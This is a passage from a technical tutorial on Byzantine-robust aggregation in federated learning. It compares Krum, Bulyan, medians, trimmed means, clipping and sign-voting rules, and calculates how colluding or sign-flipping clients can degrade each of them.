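Krum keeps one client's update and discards the rest, even when no client is malicious. Averaging ten independent honest updates would reduce the expected squared error to σ²/10, from about σ² for a single update. The running example doesn't show this difference because d lies close to the mean. With many parameters and noise spread evenly across them, even the most central honest update is roughly σ away from μ.

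Under label skew, the selected client's class mix also determines what the model learns in that round. Krum favours clients whose data resemble most others' data, so it may repeatedly pass over a client with unusual data. In the table, client e, whose class mix differs from the others', has the highest score of any honest client, 14. This is partly by design, since *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), the conference version of the Krum paper, lists biases in local datasets among the causes of Byzantine failure. In federated learning, however, the model often needs the information in those biases. The loss of the other clients' data is a likely reason for the 34-point gap between Krum's clean accuracy and FedAvg's in the FedReason experiments.

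### Multi-Krum

Multi-Krum averages m updates instead of keeping one. If all m are honest and their noise is independent, the expected squared error falls to roughly σ²/m.

Researchers use the name Multi-Krum for two procedures. In the original, the server uses Krum to select an update, removes it from the pool, and repeats this until it has selected m updates. Blanchard and colleagues showed that their guarantee for Krum also holds for this procedure when n is large enough and n − m > 2f + 2. With ten clients, m can be at most 5 with one attacker, 3 with two, and 1 with three, where the procedure is the same as Krum.

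The running example shows why the limit matters. With n = 7 and f = 2, the repeated procedure first selects d and then b. Five updates remain, so each score now covers a single neighbour. The attackers' updates are identical, so each scores 0 and one of them is selected next. The three selected updates average (1.67, 0.67), so the attack has undone much of the progress on the first coordinate.

The simpler procedure computes the scores once and averages the m updates with the lowest scores. With m = n − f = 5, it selects all five honest clients and returns (5, 0.8), the same result FedAvg would return without attackers. With m = 4, it leaves out e and returns (5, 1.25).

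Blanchard and colleagues left open whether the one-pass procedure was provably robust. Bareilles and colleagues describe their 2026 result as the first proof that it is. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had already proved a guarantee for a slightly adapted version, but its definition of robustness compares the error with the largest distance between two honest updates. Bareilles and colleagues instead compare the error with the variance of the honest updates, as *Fixing by Mixing* does, and look for the smallest κ that is valid in every case.

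For n = 10 and f = 3, their results place this smallest κ between 1.3 and 10.2 for Krum, and between 3 and 7.8 for Multi-Krum with m = 7. The ranges overlap, so they do not prove that Multi-Krum is safer in the worst case. Here, the proven upper limit for Multi-Krum is lower than Krum's only when m is 6 or 7. When attackers are a tiny fraction of a large group, it is lower once m reaches about 17% of n. The practical case for Multi-Krum rests more on experiments, and Bareilles and colleagues cite several in which it was more robust than Krum and training was faster.

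Against mean flipping, the one-pass procedure uses the same scores as Krum, so it selects attackers under the same conditions, but it averages their updates with honest ones. If three of the ten updates come from attackers and get the lowest scores, then with m = 7 the average contains three copies of −sμ and four honest updates. The table gives this average as a multiple of μ, ignoring noise.

| s | Attackers score lowest when σ/‖μ‖ is above | Krum | Multi-Krum, m = 7 | FedAvg |
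|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.72 | −0.1 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1.31 | −1 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 2.62 | −3 | −0.71 | −0.20 |

Multi-Krum still moves the model forwards at s = 0.1 and s = 1, where Krum moves it backwards. But FedAvg does better than both in every row, because under these conditions the distance rules discard only honest clients.

Multi-Krum depends more than Krum on the right value of f. If the server sets m = n − f and assumes too few attackers, m exceeds the number of honest clients, so the average must include an attacker's update. In the running example, a server that assumes f = 1 averages six updates. The two attackers still have the highest scores by a wide margin, but there are only five honest updates, so the average includes one from an attacker. The result is (3.33, 0.5) at s = 1 and (−4.17, −1) at s = 10. Nothing limits the length of that update, so a single attacker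 can control the average, just as in FedAvg. Krum with f = 1 still returns d.

The server can avoid this by choosing a smaller m. With f = 1 and m = 5, Multi-Krum again returns (5, 0.8). But if there are fewer attackers than expected, the server then discards more honest updates than it needs to.

### Large errors in one coordinate

The distance between two updates combines their differences on all coordinates, so a small difference on every coordinate can produce the same distance as a very large difference on one. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) describes an attack based on this. Every attacker sends the honest mean with one coordinate shifted by γ, the largest shift the rule still accepts.

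Replacing (1 + s)‖μ‖ with the shift size γ in the mean-flipping calculation shows that three identical attackers among ten clients beat Krum when γ is below about 1.53σ. If noise is spread evenly over d coordinates, σ is √d times the standard deviation of one coordinate. For the digit network with 199,210 parameters, √d is about 446, so the attackers can move one parameter by roughly 680 of its standard deviations, which is easily enough to reverse its sign and make it very large.

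*Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) proved that any rule that returns one of its inputs unchanged, including Krum, can fail when different clients have errors on different coordinates. For example, if five clients each have a fault that reverses the sign of a different coordinate, four of the five values on each of those coordinates are correct, but every update Krum could choose contains an error.

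### Bulyan

El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed Bulyan to limit errors in individual coordinates. It has two steps:

1. The server runs Krum, or another robust rule, repeatedly until it has selected n − 2f updates.
2. For each coordinate separately, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values closest to that median.

Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so it selects at least 2f + 3 updates. At most f of these are malicious, so the median of each coordinate lies within the range of the honest values. A single enormous value is far from the median, so Bulyan excludes it from the average. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that Bulyan reduces how far an attacker can shift a coordinate from the order of √d to the order of 1/√d.

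With seven clients, Bulyan tolerates only one attacker. The server keeps five updates and, on each coordinate, averages the three values closest to the median. Suppose it keeps updates a to e, whose values on the second coordinate are 1, 2, 1, 1 and −1. The median is 1, and the three closest values are all 1. The result is (5, 1). Bulyan therefore avoids relying on one client, but it can still remove an honest minority's contribution, here the −1 from client e.

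The number of selected updates differs between papers. Selecting n − 2f leaves only 2f + 1 updates for the last choice, two fewer than Krum needs. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* selects n − 2f − 2 instead, which leaves 2f + 3, and then averages n − 4f − 2 values per coordinate. When n is exactly 4f + 3, that version averages a single value, so it returns the median.

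Bulyan's main limitation is that it tolerates few attackers. With ten clients it tolerates one, compared with three for Krum, and with 20 clients it tolerates four, compared with eight. Its guarantee never covers attacker shares of 25% or more, so it does not apply to an experiment with three attackers among ten clients.

Bulyan's first step also inherits Krum's weakness to identical vectors near the honest group. Fang and colleagues found that their attacks on Krum transfer to Bulyan. The second step prevents an attacker from controlling the entire output, which happens in Krum when the attacker's update is selected, but reversed values that pass the first step still shift the medians. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* gives both rules the same formula for η, so their guarantees require honest updates to be equally precise. With 11 clients and two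 attackers, σ must be below 0.17‖μ‖.

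## Taking a robust centre: medians, trimmed means and clipping

Medians, trimmed means and clipping compute a new vector that should lie near the middle of the honest updates, whereas Krum and its relatives choose which updates to keep. These methods limit how far any single update can pull the new vector, so an attacker gains little by increasing the scale factor s. A minority of sign-flipped updates still moves the vector in the wrong direction, and the shift grows with the spread σ of the honest updates.

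A rule's *breakdown point* is the smallest share of malicious clients that can push its output arbitrarily far. The four rules differ in their breakdown points and in the parameters the server has to set.

| Rule | Server's settings | Attackers it withstands |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | None | Fewer than half the clients |
| Trimmed mean | Share β to cut from each end | Up to β, which must be below half |
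| Geometric median | Number of passes, a small constant ν | Less than half the total weight |
| Centred clipping | Radius τ, starting point, number of passes | Proof covers up to 10% of clients |

A high breakdown point does not make a rule accurate. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) points out that a server is safe from attack if it ignores every update and always returns zero, but it then learns nothing.

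### Coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean

Yin and colleagues analysed two rules that treat each parameter separately. For the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the n values of a parameter and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if n is even. For the trimmed mean, it removes the largest fraction β and the smallest fraction β of the values, then averages the rest. The trimmed mean is the plain average when β = 0 and becomes the median as β approaches one half.

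In the running example at s = 1, the seven values on the first coordinate are −5, −5, 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6, and those on the second are −1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1 and 2. The median is (5, 1). Cutting two values from each end leaves 4, 5 and 5 on the first coordinate and −1, 1 and 1 on the second, so the trimmed mean is (4.67, 0.33). At s = 3 the attackers' values become −15 and −3. They are still the two lowest on each coordinate, so the median and trimmed mean don't change, whereas the FedAvg result falls from (2.14, 0.29) to (−0.71, −0.29).

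The trimmed mean works only if β is large enough. If the server expects one attacker and cuts one value from each end, one flipped value stays in each average. The result is (2.8, 0.2) at s = 1, (0.8, −0.2) at s = 3 and (−6.2, −1.6) at s = 10, and both coordinates keep falling without limit as s grows. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, proved that guessing too high also adds error in the worst case. Any rule that guards against three attackers among ten clients has a worst-case squared error of at least 3/7 of the honest variance, even when nobody attacks. For a rule that guards against one attacker, the minimum is 1/9.

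### The worst-case shift

Suppose the honest values of one coordinate follow a normal distribution with a positive mean μ and standard deviation σ. A share δ of attackers does the most damage by placing all their values below every honest one. Fang and colleagues proved this for the trimmed mean and used the same attack on the median. The values can sit just below the lowest honest value, because moving them further down doesn't change the aggregate.

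The median has half of all values below it. The attackers supply δ of these, so only ½ − δ come from honest clients, who make up 1 − δ of the total. The median therefore falls at the honest values' quantile

(½ − δ) / (1 − δ)

For δ = 0.3, this is 0.2/0.7, or 28.6%. In a normal distribution, 28.6% of values lie more than 0.57σ below the mean, so the median moves by 0.57σ.

A trimmed mean that cuts 30% from each end removes all the attackers' values at the bottom. At the top it removes 30% of the total, all of them honest, which is 43% of the honest values. It then averages the remaining share p = (1 − 2δ)/(1 − δ), the lowest 57% of the honest values. With Φ for the normal distribution function and φ for its density, that average lies below μ by

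σ · φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) / p

which is 0.69σ at δ = 0.3. The median under attack is the middle value of this same lowest 57%. The trimmed mean moves further because it also averages in the long lower tail.

| Attackers' share δ | Median moves by | Trimmed mean with β = δ moves by |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14σ | 0.21σ |
| 20% | 0.32σ | 0.42σ |
| 30% | 0.57σ | 0.69σ |
| 40% | 0.97σ | 1.09σ |

These figures are for large groups. With exactly ten clients and three attackers, the expected shifts are 0.56σ and 0.62σ.

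If the shift is larger than a coordinate's mean, the coordinate changes sign and the model moves backwards on that parameter. Xie and colleagues give an example with honest values of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and attackers' values of −4 and −2. The honest mean is 0.1, but the median of all five values is −0.1. With 12 attackers among 25 clients, as in their CIFAR-10 experiment, the median can be the lowest of the 13 honest values, which is on average 1.67σ below the mean, so even coordinates with fairly consistent updates can change sign.

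### Mean flipping on weak coordinates

Attackers who send −sμ don't always reach the worst case. If μ is small compared with σ, −sμ lies among the honest values instead of below them, and the median falls only as far as −sμ. With many clients and δ = 0.3, the median is the larger of μ − 0.57σ and −sμ, so it still turns negative once σ exceeds 1.77μ, however small s is.

The trimmed mean behaves differently here because it keeps flipped values that lie near the middle. When σ is very large, the 40% of values left after trimming are the attackers' 30% and 10% from honest clients, which average μ. The trimmed mean is then (0.25 − 0.75s)μ. The table shows each rule's output on such a coordinate when σ is at least 30 times μ.

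| s | FedAvg | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.67μ | 0.18μ | −0.1μ |
| 1 | 0.4μ | −0.5μ | −μ |
| 3 | −0.2μ | −2μ | −3μ |

On these coordinates both rules do worse than averaging, because three identical values near the middle influence the result more than the widely scattered honest ones. Mean flipping defeats Krum in the same way. The −0.1μ in the first row is consistent with Xie and colleagues' finding that the median failed at s = 0.1 as well as at s = 10.

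### Why own-update flipping does less

When each attacker reverses its own update, the flipped values scatter as the honest ones do. Suppose a share q of clients would honestly send a positive value on some coordinate. An attacker's value is then positive with probability 1 − q, and the overall share of positive values is

(1 − δ)q + δ(1 − q)

If q is above one half and δ is below one half, this share is also above one half, so the median stays positive. The scale factor s doesn't affect the share, because multiplying a number by s doesn't change its sign. In a large group, own-update flipping therefore cannot reverse the median on any coordinate where most clients' honest values have the correct sign, though with ten clients this can still happen by chance.

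The attack does slow training. For normal values with μ much smaller than σ, the median is approximately

μ · (1 − 2δ) / (1 − δ + δ/s)

At δ = 0.3, this is 0.4μ for s = 1, the same as FedAvg's output, and 0.5μ for s = 3, where FedAvg's output is −0.2μ. Own-update flipping moves the median by the full worst-case 0.57σ only when μ is much larger than σ, so that nearly all the flipped values fall below the honest ones. The shift is then a small fraction of μ and does little harm.

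Some benchmarks use this milder attack. *FedSecurity* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2023), a software library for testing attacks and defences, has a "flipping mode" in which a client that has trained w into w + u sends w − u. This is own-update flipping at s = 1, so a good score for the median in that mode is weak evidence of how it performs under mean flipping.

Flipping the model's weights, as in the FedSV experiments, is a harsher attack. The resulting update, −2w − u, lies far outside the honest range wherever the old weight w is large compared with σ, so the attackers get the full shift on nearly all of those parameters. The shift pushes each weight towards zero, which opposes the honest update on some coordinates and reinforces it on others.

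### The geometric median

The *geometric median* is the point z with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

minimise Σ pᵢ‖z − uᵢ‖

Here pᵢ is client i's weight, as in FedAvg. The rule is robust because the distances are not squared. Minimising squared distances would give the average, on which an update's pull grows with its distance. With plain distances, each update's pull on z equals its weight, however far away the update is.

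Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, used this rule under the name RFA. No closed formula exists for the geometric median, so they adapted an iteration due to Weiszfeld:

1. Start from some point z.
2. Give each update the weight βᵢ = pᵢ / max(ν, ‖z − uᵢ‖).
3. Replace z with the weighted average Σβᵢuᵢ / Σβᵢ, and repeat.

The constant ν, set to 10⁻⁶ in the original RFA experiments, prevents division by zero. Those experiments stopped after three passes, as did *FedSECA* (2024) when it tested RFA against other rules.

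In the running example at s = 1, the iteration starts from the average, (2.14, 0.29), then moves to (3.49, 0.55), (4.08, 0.75) and (4.19, 0.88). The geometric median is about (4.27, 0.91). Tripling the size of the attackers' updates moves the median by about 0.002, because they still pull with the same force and in almost the same direction.

Three passes are less robust than the exact solution. At s = 3 they reach (4.13, 0.78). Each pass removes only part of the initial error, so at s = 100 the result still points backwards after the third pass. Starting from the zero update, which represents the current model, avoids this problem because the attackers' distant updates get tiny weights from the first pass onwards.

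The exact geometric median tolerates attackers with less than half the total weight. If they hold 30%, the median lies at most 3.5 times as far from μ as the farthest honest update. Pillutla and colleagues weight clients by their number of examples, so a single client could exceed the one-half limit by overstating how much data it has. They also exclude fully Byzantine clients, because each client computes its own βᵢ and the server has no access to individual updates. A server with access to the updates can compute each βᵢ itself.

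### Comparing it with the coordinate-wise rules

For a model with many parameters and noise spread evenly across them, a balance of forces gives the worst-case shift. Honest updates lie about σ from μ, where σ now means the spread of whole updates, and their noise directions largely cancel. If all the attackers pull in one direction, the geometric median moves that way by about

σ · δ / √(1 − 2δ)

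until the honest clients' pull balances theirs. At δ = 0.3 this is 0.47σ. If attackers shift every coordinate by the worst-case amount, the median moves by 0.57σ in total and the trimmed mean by 0.69σ, so the geometric median is the most accurate of the three here. Mean flipping reverses it once σ exceeds 2.1‖μ‖, for any s. Krum's threshold, estimated earlier, is lower than this at s = 0.1 and s = 1 but higher at s = 3.

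Under the same assumptions, own-update flipping doesn't reverse the geometric median. At zero, an update and its flipped version pull the median in opposite directions with equal force, whatever the value of s, so the honest majority's pull is stronger.

The coordinate-wise rules are better when an attacker concentrates on one parameter, because they limit the shift to 0.57 or 0.69 of that parameter's standard deviation. The geometric median limits only the total length of the shift, so attackers can put all of it on one parameter. In the digit network, which has 199,210 parameters, that could move the parameter by about 210 of its standard deviations, compared with roughly 680 under Krum.

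The geometric median is also preferable to the coordinate-wise median when honest clients change different coordinates. If three honest clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which discards all three updates, while the geometric median is their average, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓).

None of these rules works well for very large models. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) compares them with estimators whose error does not grow with d, provided the variance of the honest updates is bounded in every direction. If that bound is the only assumption, the error of the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean can grow with √d. The estimate above implies the same growth for the geometric median, because σ is √d times the standard deviation of one coordinate.

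### Centred clipping

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proposed a rule that keeps every client but shortens updates that lie far from a chosen centre v. The server computes

v′ = v + (1/n) Σ (uᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖uᵢ − v‖)

An update within distance τ of the centre v counts in full, and a more distant one counts as if it lay at distance τ in the same direction. By default, v is the previous round's aggregate and the server makes one pass.

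Clipping limits an update's length without changing its direction. With v = (0, 0) and τ = 5 in the running example, the attackers' updates become (−4.90, −0.98) at both s = 1 and s = 3. The output is (1.94, 0.25) in both cases, so the attackers still cancel much of the honest progress. This output is much better than FedAvg's at s = 3 but slightly worse at s = 1, because clipping also shortens four of the honest updates.

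Even a small minority of attackers can reverse training, not just slow it, if honest updates are noisy. After clipping, an honest update has length at most τ, and only part of that length points along μ. In mean flipping, attackers can send a noiseless vector that points directly opposite to μ. If clipping around zero shortens every update and three in ten workers are attackers, they reverse the result once σ exceeds 2.1‖μ‖, the same threshold as for the geometric median.

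Clipping works considerably better with a good centre. If the previous aggregate was (5, 1) and τ = 2, none of the five honest updates is clipped. Each attacker can move the output by at most τ/n, or 0.29, and the result is (4.44, 0.75) for any s. Further passes do not bring the output closer to the honest mean, because the attackers move it again each time, and it settles near (4.21, 0.66). With a very small τ, every update moves the output by the same distance, so repeated passes lead to the geometric median, while a very large τ gives the plain average.

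The server doesn't need f, but τ should match the spread of the honest updates, and the centre can be wrong if an earlier attack succeeded. Karimireddy and colleagues' guarantee includes a term for this initial error. Each pass multiplies the term by 9.7δ, so at δ = 0.1 it shrinks by only 3% per pass. The remaining squared error is bounded by 4,000δ times the expected squared distance between two honest updates. They did not try to tighten these constants. The proof doesn't cover the common test with 30% attackers.

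### Skewed data and noisy updates

A median can be wrong even when there are no attackers. Karimireddy and colleagues describe a skewed distribution with mean 1.5 and median 1.26, where the gap remains however many clients take part. They also trained models on a digit dataset where each class was half as common as the one before, with one image per client per step. Most gradients then came from the two most common classes, and models trained with the median, the geometric median or Krum learned only those two. Models trained with the trimmed mean or centred clipping were not limited to those classes.

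This dependence on skewness also appears in Yin and colleagues' guarantees. For IID data with N examples per client, they proved that the trimmed mean's error is of order

δ/√N + 1/√(nN)

For strongly convex losses, no method can improve on this dependence on δ, n and N by more than logarithmic factors. Skewness adds an error of order 1/N to the median, which matters when clients have few examples. But the median's proof assumes only that skewness is bounded, while the trimmed mean's assumes that extreme gradients are exponentially rare.

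For ten clients, three of them attackers, *Fixing by Mixing* gives upper bounds on κ, the error measure already used for Krum, of 7.9 for the trimmed mean and 12.3 for both kinds of median. No rule can have a κ below 0.75. These bounds favour the trimmed mean, while the earlier calculation for normally distributed values favoured the median, because the bounds also cover honest values that are badly skewed.

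*Worker momentum* reduces the spread before aggregation. Each client sends a running average of its gradients, for example 0.1 times the new gradient plus 0.9 times the previous average. If the noise is independent from round to round, this cuts σ by a factor of about 4.4, so the median's shift falls from 0.57 to 0.13 of the original σ. Momentum doesn't remove lasting differences caused by label skew. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that some use of history is necessary, because rules that use only the current round's gradients can retain an error proportional to δσ² however long training continues.

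The second is *nearest neighbour mixing*, which *Fixing by Mixing* introduced. The server replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, including itself, and then applies a robust rule. In the running example, each honest update becomes (5, 0.8), and each attacker's becomes (0.8, −0.2) because its five nearest updates include three honest ones. The median, trimmed mean and geometric median then all return (5, 0.8), which is the exact honest mean, including client e's contribution. Mixing separates honest and flipped updates less cleanly when σ is large enough for flipped updates to be among the honest clients' nearest neighbours. The server again needs an estimate of f.

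## Majority votes on signs

A median limits how far a flipped update can move a parameter, but the server still uses the size of the middle value, whereas a majority vote uses only signs. Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues studied this rule in *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* (2018). Each client sends only the sign of each coordinate, which takes one bit instead of a full number. The server counts the votes on each coordinate and moves that parameter by a fixed step h in the winning direction.

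The scale factor s has no effect on a vote. In the running example, both attackers vote negative on both coordinates. Positive wins the first coordinate by 5 votes to 2 but the second by only 4 to 3, because honest client e also votes negative there. The server moves both parameters by +h, whether s is 1 or 1,000. A third attacker voting the same way would tie the second coordinate at 4 to 4.

Voting loses information even when nobody attacks. The honest mean is (5, 0.8), yet both parameters move by the same amount. The step also doesn't shrink with the gradient, so the server has to reduce h for the model to settle. Bernstein and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Without attackers, majority voting reached a slightly lower test accuracy than averaging the gradients.

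*Distributed Training with Heterogeneous Data* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) proved that with an odd number of clients and a non-zero median, the majority vote always matches the sign of the coordinate-wise median. An attack that reverses the median's sign on some coordinate therefore reverses the vote there too.

### How an attack shrinks the margin

Count a correct vote as +1 and a wrong vote as −1, and call the average over all clients the *margin*. If an honest vote is right with probability p, its expected value is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. A client that reverses its own update contributes −(2p − 1) instead. With a share δ of such attackers, the expected margin is

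(1 − δ)(2p − 1) − δ(2p − 1) = (1 − 2δ)(2p − 1)

If three in ten voters are attackers, 40% of the original margin remains. FedAvg keeps the same fraction of the honest mean at s = 1, but attackers cannot do more damage under voting by increasing s. *FeedSign* (2025), a method for fine-tuning large models with one-bit votes, gives an equivalent formula for the expected number of wrong votes.

With n = 100 and p = 0.6, the expected number of correct votes is 60, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or 4.9. The majority is wrong if fewer than 50 votes are correct, which is more than two standard deviations below the mean and happens about 2% of the time. If 30 clients reverse their own votes, the honest clients supply 42 correct votes on average and the attackers supply 12. The expected total falls to 54, and the majority is wrong about 21% of the time.

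Now suppose the same 30 attackers know the true sign and all vote against it. None of their votes are correct, so the expected number of correct votes is 42 and the majority is wrong about 97% of the time. The table repeats both calculations for other attacker shares.

| Attackers among 100 clients | Majority wrong, own-update flipping | Majority wrong, all vote against the true sign |
|---|---|---|
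| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 5% | 19% |
| 20 | 11% | 68% |
| 30 | 21% | 97% |
| 40 | 34% | over 99% |

Adding clients reduces the error under own-update flipping but increases it under the coordinated attack. With 1,000 clients and 30% attackers, the error is 0.5% in the first case and almost 100% in the second. Chance matters more in small groups. With ten clients, the majority is wrong about 26% of the time without attackers and 40% of the time when three clients flip their own updates.

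A moderate error rate slows training without stopping it. Park and Lee proved a bound on the average gradient after T rounds that is proportional to

1 / ((1 − 2P)√T)

where P is the highest error rate on any coordinate in any round and must be below one half. Going from 2% to 21% raises the bound by a factor of about 1.6, so the server needs about 2.7 times as many rounds to reach the same value.

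### Which attackers the guarantee covers

Bernstein and colleagues proved that majority voting converges with any attacker share below one half, yet in the table 20% of clients are enough to make most votes wrong. Both results are correct because the theorem covers only *blind multiplicative adversaries*, which multiply each coordinate of their own gradient by a number they must choose before seeing the gradient. They can rescale the gradient, reverse it or randomise its signs, but they cannot learn the true sign, alone or with others, and then vote against it.

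The theorem also requires each client's gradient to be an unbiased estimate of the same true gradient, with noise that is symmetric and has a single peak. This fits IID data. In the resulting bound, the term for gradient noise is proportional to

1 / ((1 − 2δ)√n)

At δ = 0.3 the attack multiplies this term by 2.5, which the server could offset with 6.25 times as many clients.

Mengoli, Moll and colleagues (2025), in *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote*, analysed attackers who know the true gradient, see the honest clients' gradients and collude. Their best strategy in a given round is for everyone to vote against the true sign. The honest clients win on average only if (1 − δ)p is above one half, which gives the condition

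δ < 1 − 1/(2p)

If each honest client sends the correct sign with probability p = 0.6, the majority vote tolerates attackers only when they make up less than one sixth of clients. The limit is 29% at p = 0.7 and 44% at p = 0.9, and it approaches one half only if honest clients are almost never wrong.

Attackers can come close to this without knowing the true sign. If the noise is normal, p = 0.6 corresponds to a gradient about a quarter as large as its standard deviation. Thirty attackers who average their own honest gradients then find the correct sign about 92% of the time, and if they all vote against the sign they find, the majority is wrong in about 89% of votes. With IID data, coordination alone can therefore defeat the rule well below the 50% limit.

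As training converges, gradients shrink relative to their noise, so p falls towards one half and the tolerance for colluders falls towards zero. Bernstein and colleagues measured the ratio of gradient to noise while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. By about epoch 40, every coordinate's gradient was less than 1.15 times its standard deviation. If the noise is normal, this means p was below 0.88 for every coordinate.

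Worker momentum counteracts this. With the 4.4-fold noise reduction from the previous section's example, p rises from 0.6 to about 0.87 and the limit for colluders rises from 17% to 42%, if the gradient changes slowly.

Bernstein and colleagues used own-update flipping in their experiments, which their theorem covers. On ImageNet, with seven machines and momentum, the model still learned when three machines reversed their votes. Lowering the learning rate fixed a slight instability in training. On CIFAR-10, again with seven machines but without momentum, they compared voting with Multi-Krum at s = 10. Multi-Krum was set to tolerate two attackers and failed completely when there were more, while the accuracy of majority voting declined more gradually. This comparison favours voting, since the large scale factor can harm only Multi-Krum.

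### RSA: limiting each client's pull

In RSA, the defence that Li and colleagues proposed, each client keeps its own model xᵢ instead of starting every round from the server's model w. A penalty draws the two together. The clients and server jointly minimise

Σ [Fᵢ(xᵢ) + λ‖xᵢ − w‖₁] + f₀(w)

Here Fᵢ is client i's loss, f₀ is an ordinary regularisation term, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences over all coordinates. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. An absolute value has a slope of +1 or −1 however large it is, so the server's update contains only signs:

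w′ = w + hλ · Σ sign(xᵢ − w) − h∇f₀(w)

Each client also takes a gradient step on its own loss and moves each parameter by hλ towards the server's value. A Byzantine client can send any model, but it cannot move a parameter of w by more than hλ in one round.

Unlike in majority voting, the size of the server's step depends on the margin of the vote. A result of 5 to 2 moves the parameter by 3hλ, and 4 to 3 moves it by hλ. Another difference is that each client votes on whether its own value for the parameter is above or below the server's.

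Flipping the sign of a model therefore doesn't always produce a vote against the honest clients. In the earlier weight-flipping example, with a server model of (20, −10) and an honest model of (25, −9), the honest client pulls both parameters up. An attacker that multiplies the honest model by −4 sends (−100, 36), which pulls the first parameter down but the second up.

Li and colleagues proved that for strongly convex losses, RSA approaches the solution that the honest clients would reach together, with some remaining error. The Byzantine contribution to the squared error grows in proportion to λ²f², so a smaller λ reduces it. But λ must be at least as large as the largest coordinate of any honest client's gradient at the joint solution. Otherwise the clients may settle on different models, and the server's model may differ from the joint solution even without attackers. Label skew makes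 these local gradients larger and so requires a larger λ, which gives each attacker more influence.

Li and colleagues tested sign flipping on MNIST. Plain averaging failed, RSA performed about as well as the geometric median, and the coordinate-wise median did slightly worse. They used λ = 0.07 with four attackers and 0.01 with eight, along with different step sizes. Such tuning requires knowing the number of attackers. Without attackers, RSA and the geometric median stayed close to plain averaging and clearly outperformed Krum and the coordinate-wise median.

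RSA did better than its competitors on strongly skewed data, where each digit belonged to only two clients. Every attacker in that test copied the message of one honest client, so the result is weak evidence about sign flipping. With eight attackers, RSA came close to 60%, roughly the best accuracy possible without the attackers' data, while Krum and both medians failed. RSA's λ was 0.5, much larger than in the IID tests.

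### Learning which votes to reverse

A client that always votes wrongly is as informative as one that always votes correctly, provided the server knows which is which. Park and Lee's signSGD-FD (for "federated defense") uses this idea. They treat each vote as a noisy copy of one hidden bit, the sign of the true gradient. *signSGD* (2018) had already described majority voting as the best way to decode such copies when all are equally reliable. If client i's vote is wrong with probability εᵢ, the best decision instead gives that vote the weight

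wᵢ = ln((1 − εᵢ)/εᵢ)

An honest client with ε = 0.4 gets a weight of 0.41. If it reverses every vote, ε becomes 0.6 and the weight becomes −0.41, so the server flips each vote back to the honest one. A client that votes at random has ε = 0.5 and gets a weight of 0.

The next table shows how often the result is wrong when 30 of 100 clients reverse each vote with probability r. Honest votes are again right with probability 0.6, and the weighted vote uses the ideal weights.

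| r | Majority vote wrong | Weighted vote wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 0.25 | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 7.8% | 4.4% |
| 0.75 | 13.2% | 3.6% |
| 1 (full reversal) | 20.7% | 2.1% |

Attackers damage the weighted vote most by choosing r = 0.5, where their votes contain no information. A rule that removed the flippers would also have an error of 4.4% at r = 1, because it would rely on 70 votes instead of 100.

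In practice the server doesn't know ε, so it estimates it by comparing each client's votes with the results of previous weighted votes:

1. All clients start with a weight of 1.
2. During an initial phase, the server counts how often each client disagreed with the result, over all coordinates and rounds so far, and updates its weight.
3. After that phase, it keeps a separate estimate for each client on each coordinate, which gradually replaces the initial one.

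The initial phase lasted 50 rounds on MNIST, 100 on CIFAR-10 and 500 on CIFAR-100. In a test on CIFAR-10 with six attackers among 15 clients, accuracy fell noticeably when the server used unweighted votes during this phase, because wrong results distorted the server's estimates.

Park and Lee ran their experiments with 15 clients, IID data and the same attackers throughout training. They used a small convolutional network with about 500,000 parameters for MNIST and a ResNet-56 with about 850,000 for the other two datasets. They present the accuracies as curves over training rounds, which show the following pattern:

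| Attack | Majority vote | signSGD-FD |
|---|---|---|
| r = 1, attackers in the minority | Accuracy falls sharply as attackers are added | Almost the same accuracy as without an attack |
| r = 1, 9 attackers | – | Fails to converge |
| r = 0.5, more and more attackers | Less accurate than signSGD-FD | Accuracy falls gradually |
| r = 0.5, 12 attackers | Still learns | Still learns |

With six attackers and varying r, signSGD-FD was most accurate at r = 0 and r = 1 and least accurate at r = 0.5, though the drop in accuracy was modest. This matches the calculation above. At r = 1 with six attackers, it also outperformed three other sign-based methods. One of them, from *Stochastic-Sign SGD for Federated Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (2020), gives suspected attackers zero weight instead of a negative weight.

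These tests don't include colluding attackers, who could turn the weights against the honest clients. The server judges a client's reliability by how often it agrees with the result of the vote, not with the true sign. Suppose 30 attackers in 100 clients all vote against the true sign from the first round, with p = 0.6. They win about 97% of the votes, so they appear reliable and receive a weight of about 3.6. Honest clients disagree with the result nearly 60% of the time and receive a negative weight. From the next round on, the server reverses the honest clients' votes and amplifies the attackers' votes.

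An attacker can also build up a good record before it attacks. Because the estimate is an average over past rounds, a client that votes honestly for 100 rounds and then reverses every vote keeps a positive weight for almost another 100 rounds. Its weight declines during that time, but its votes still push the result in the wrong direction.

### When client data differ

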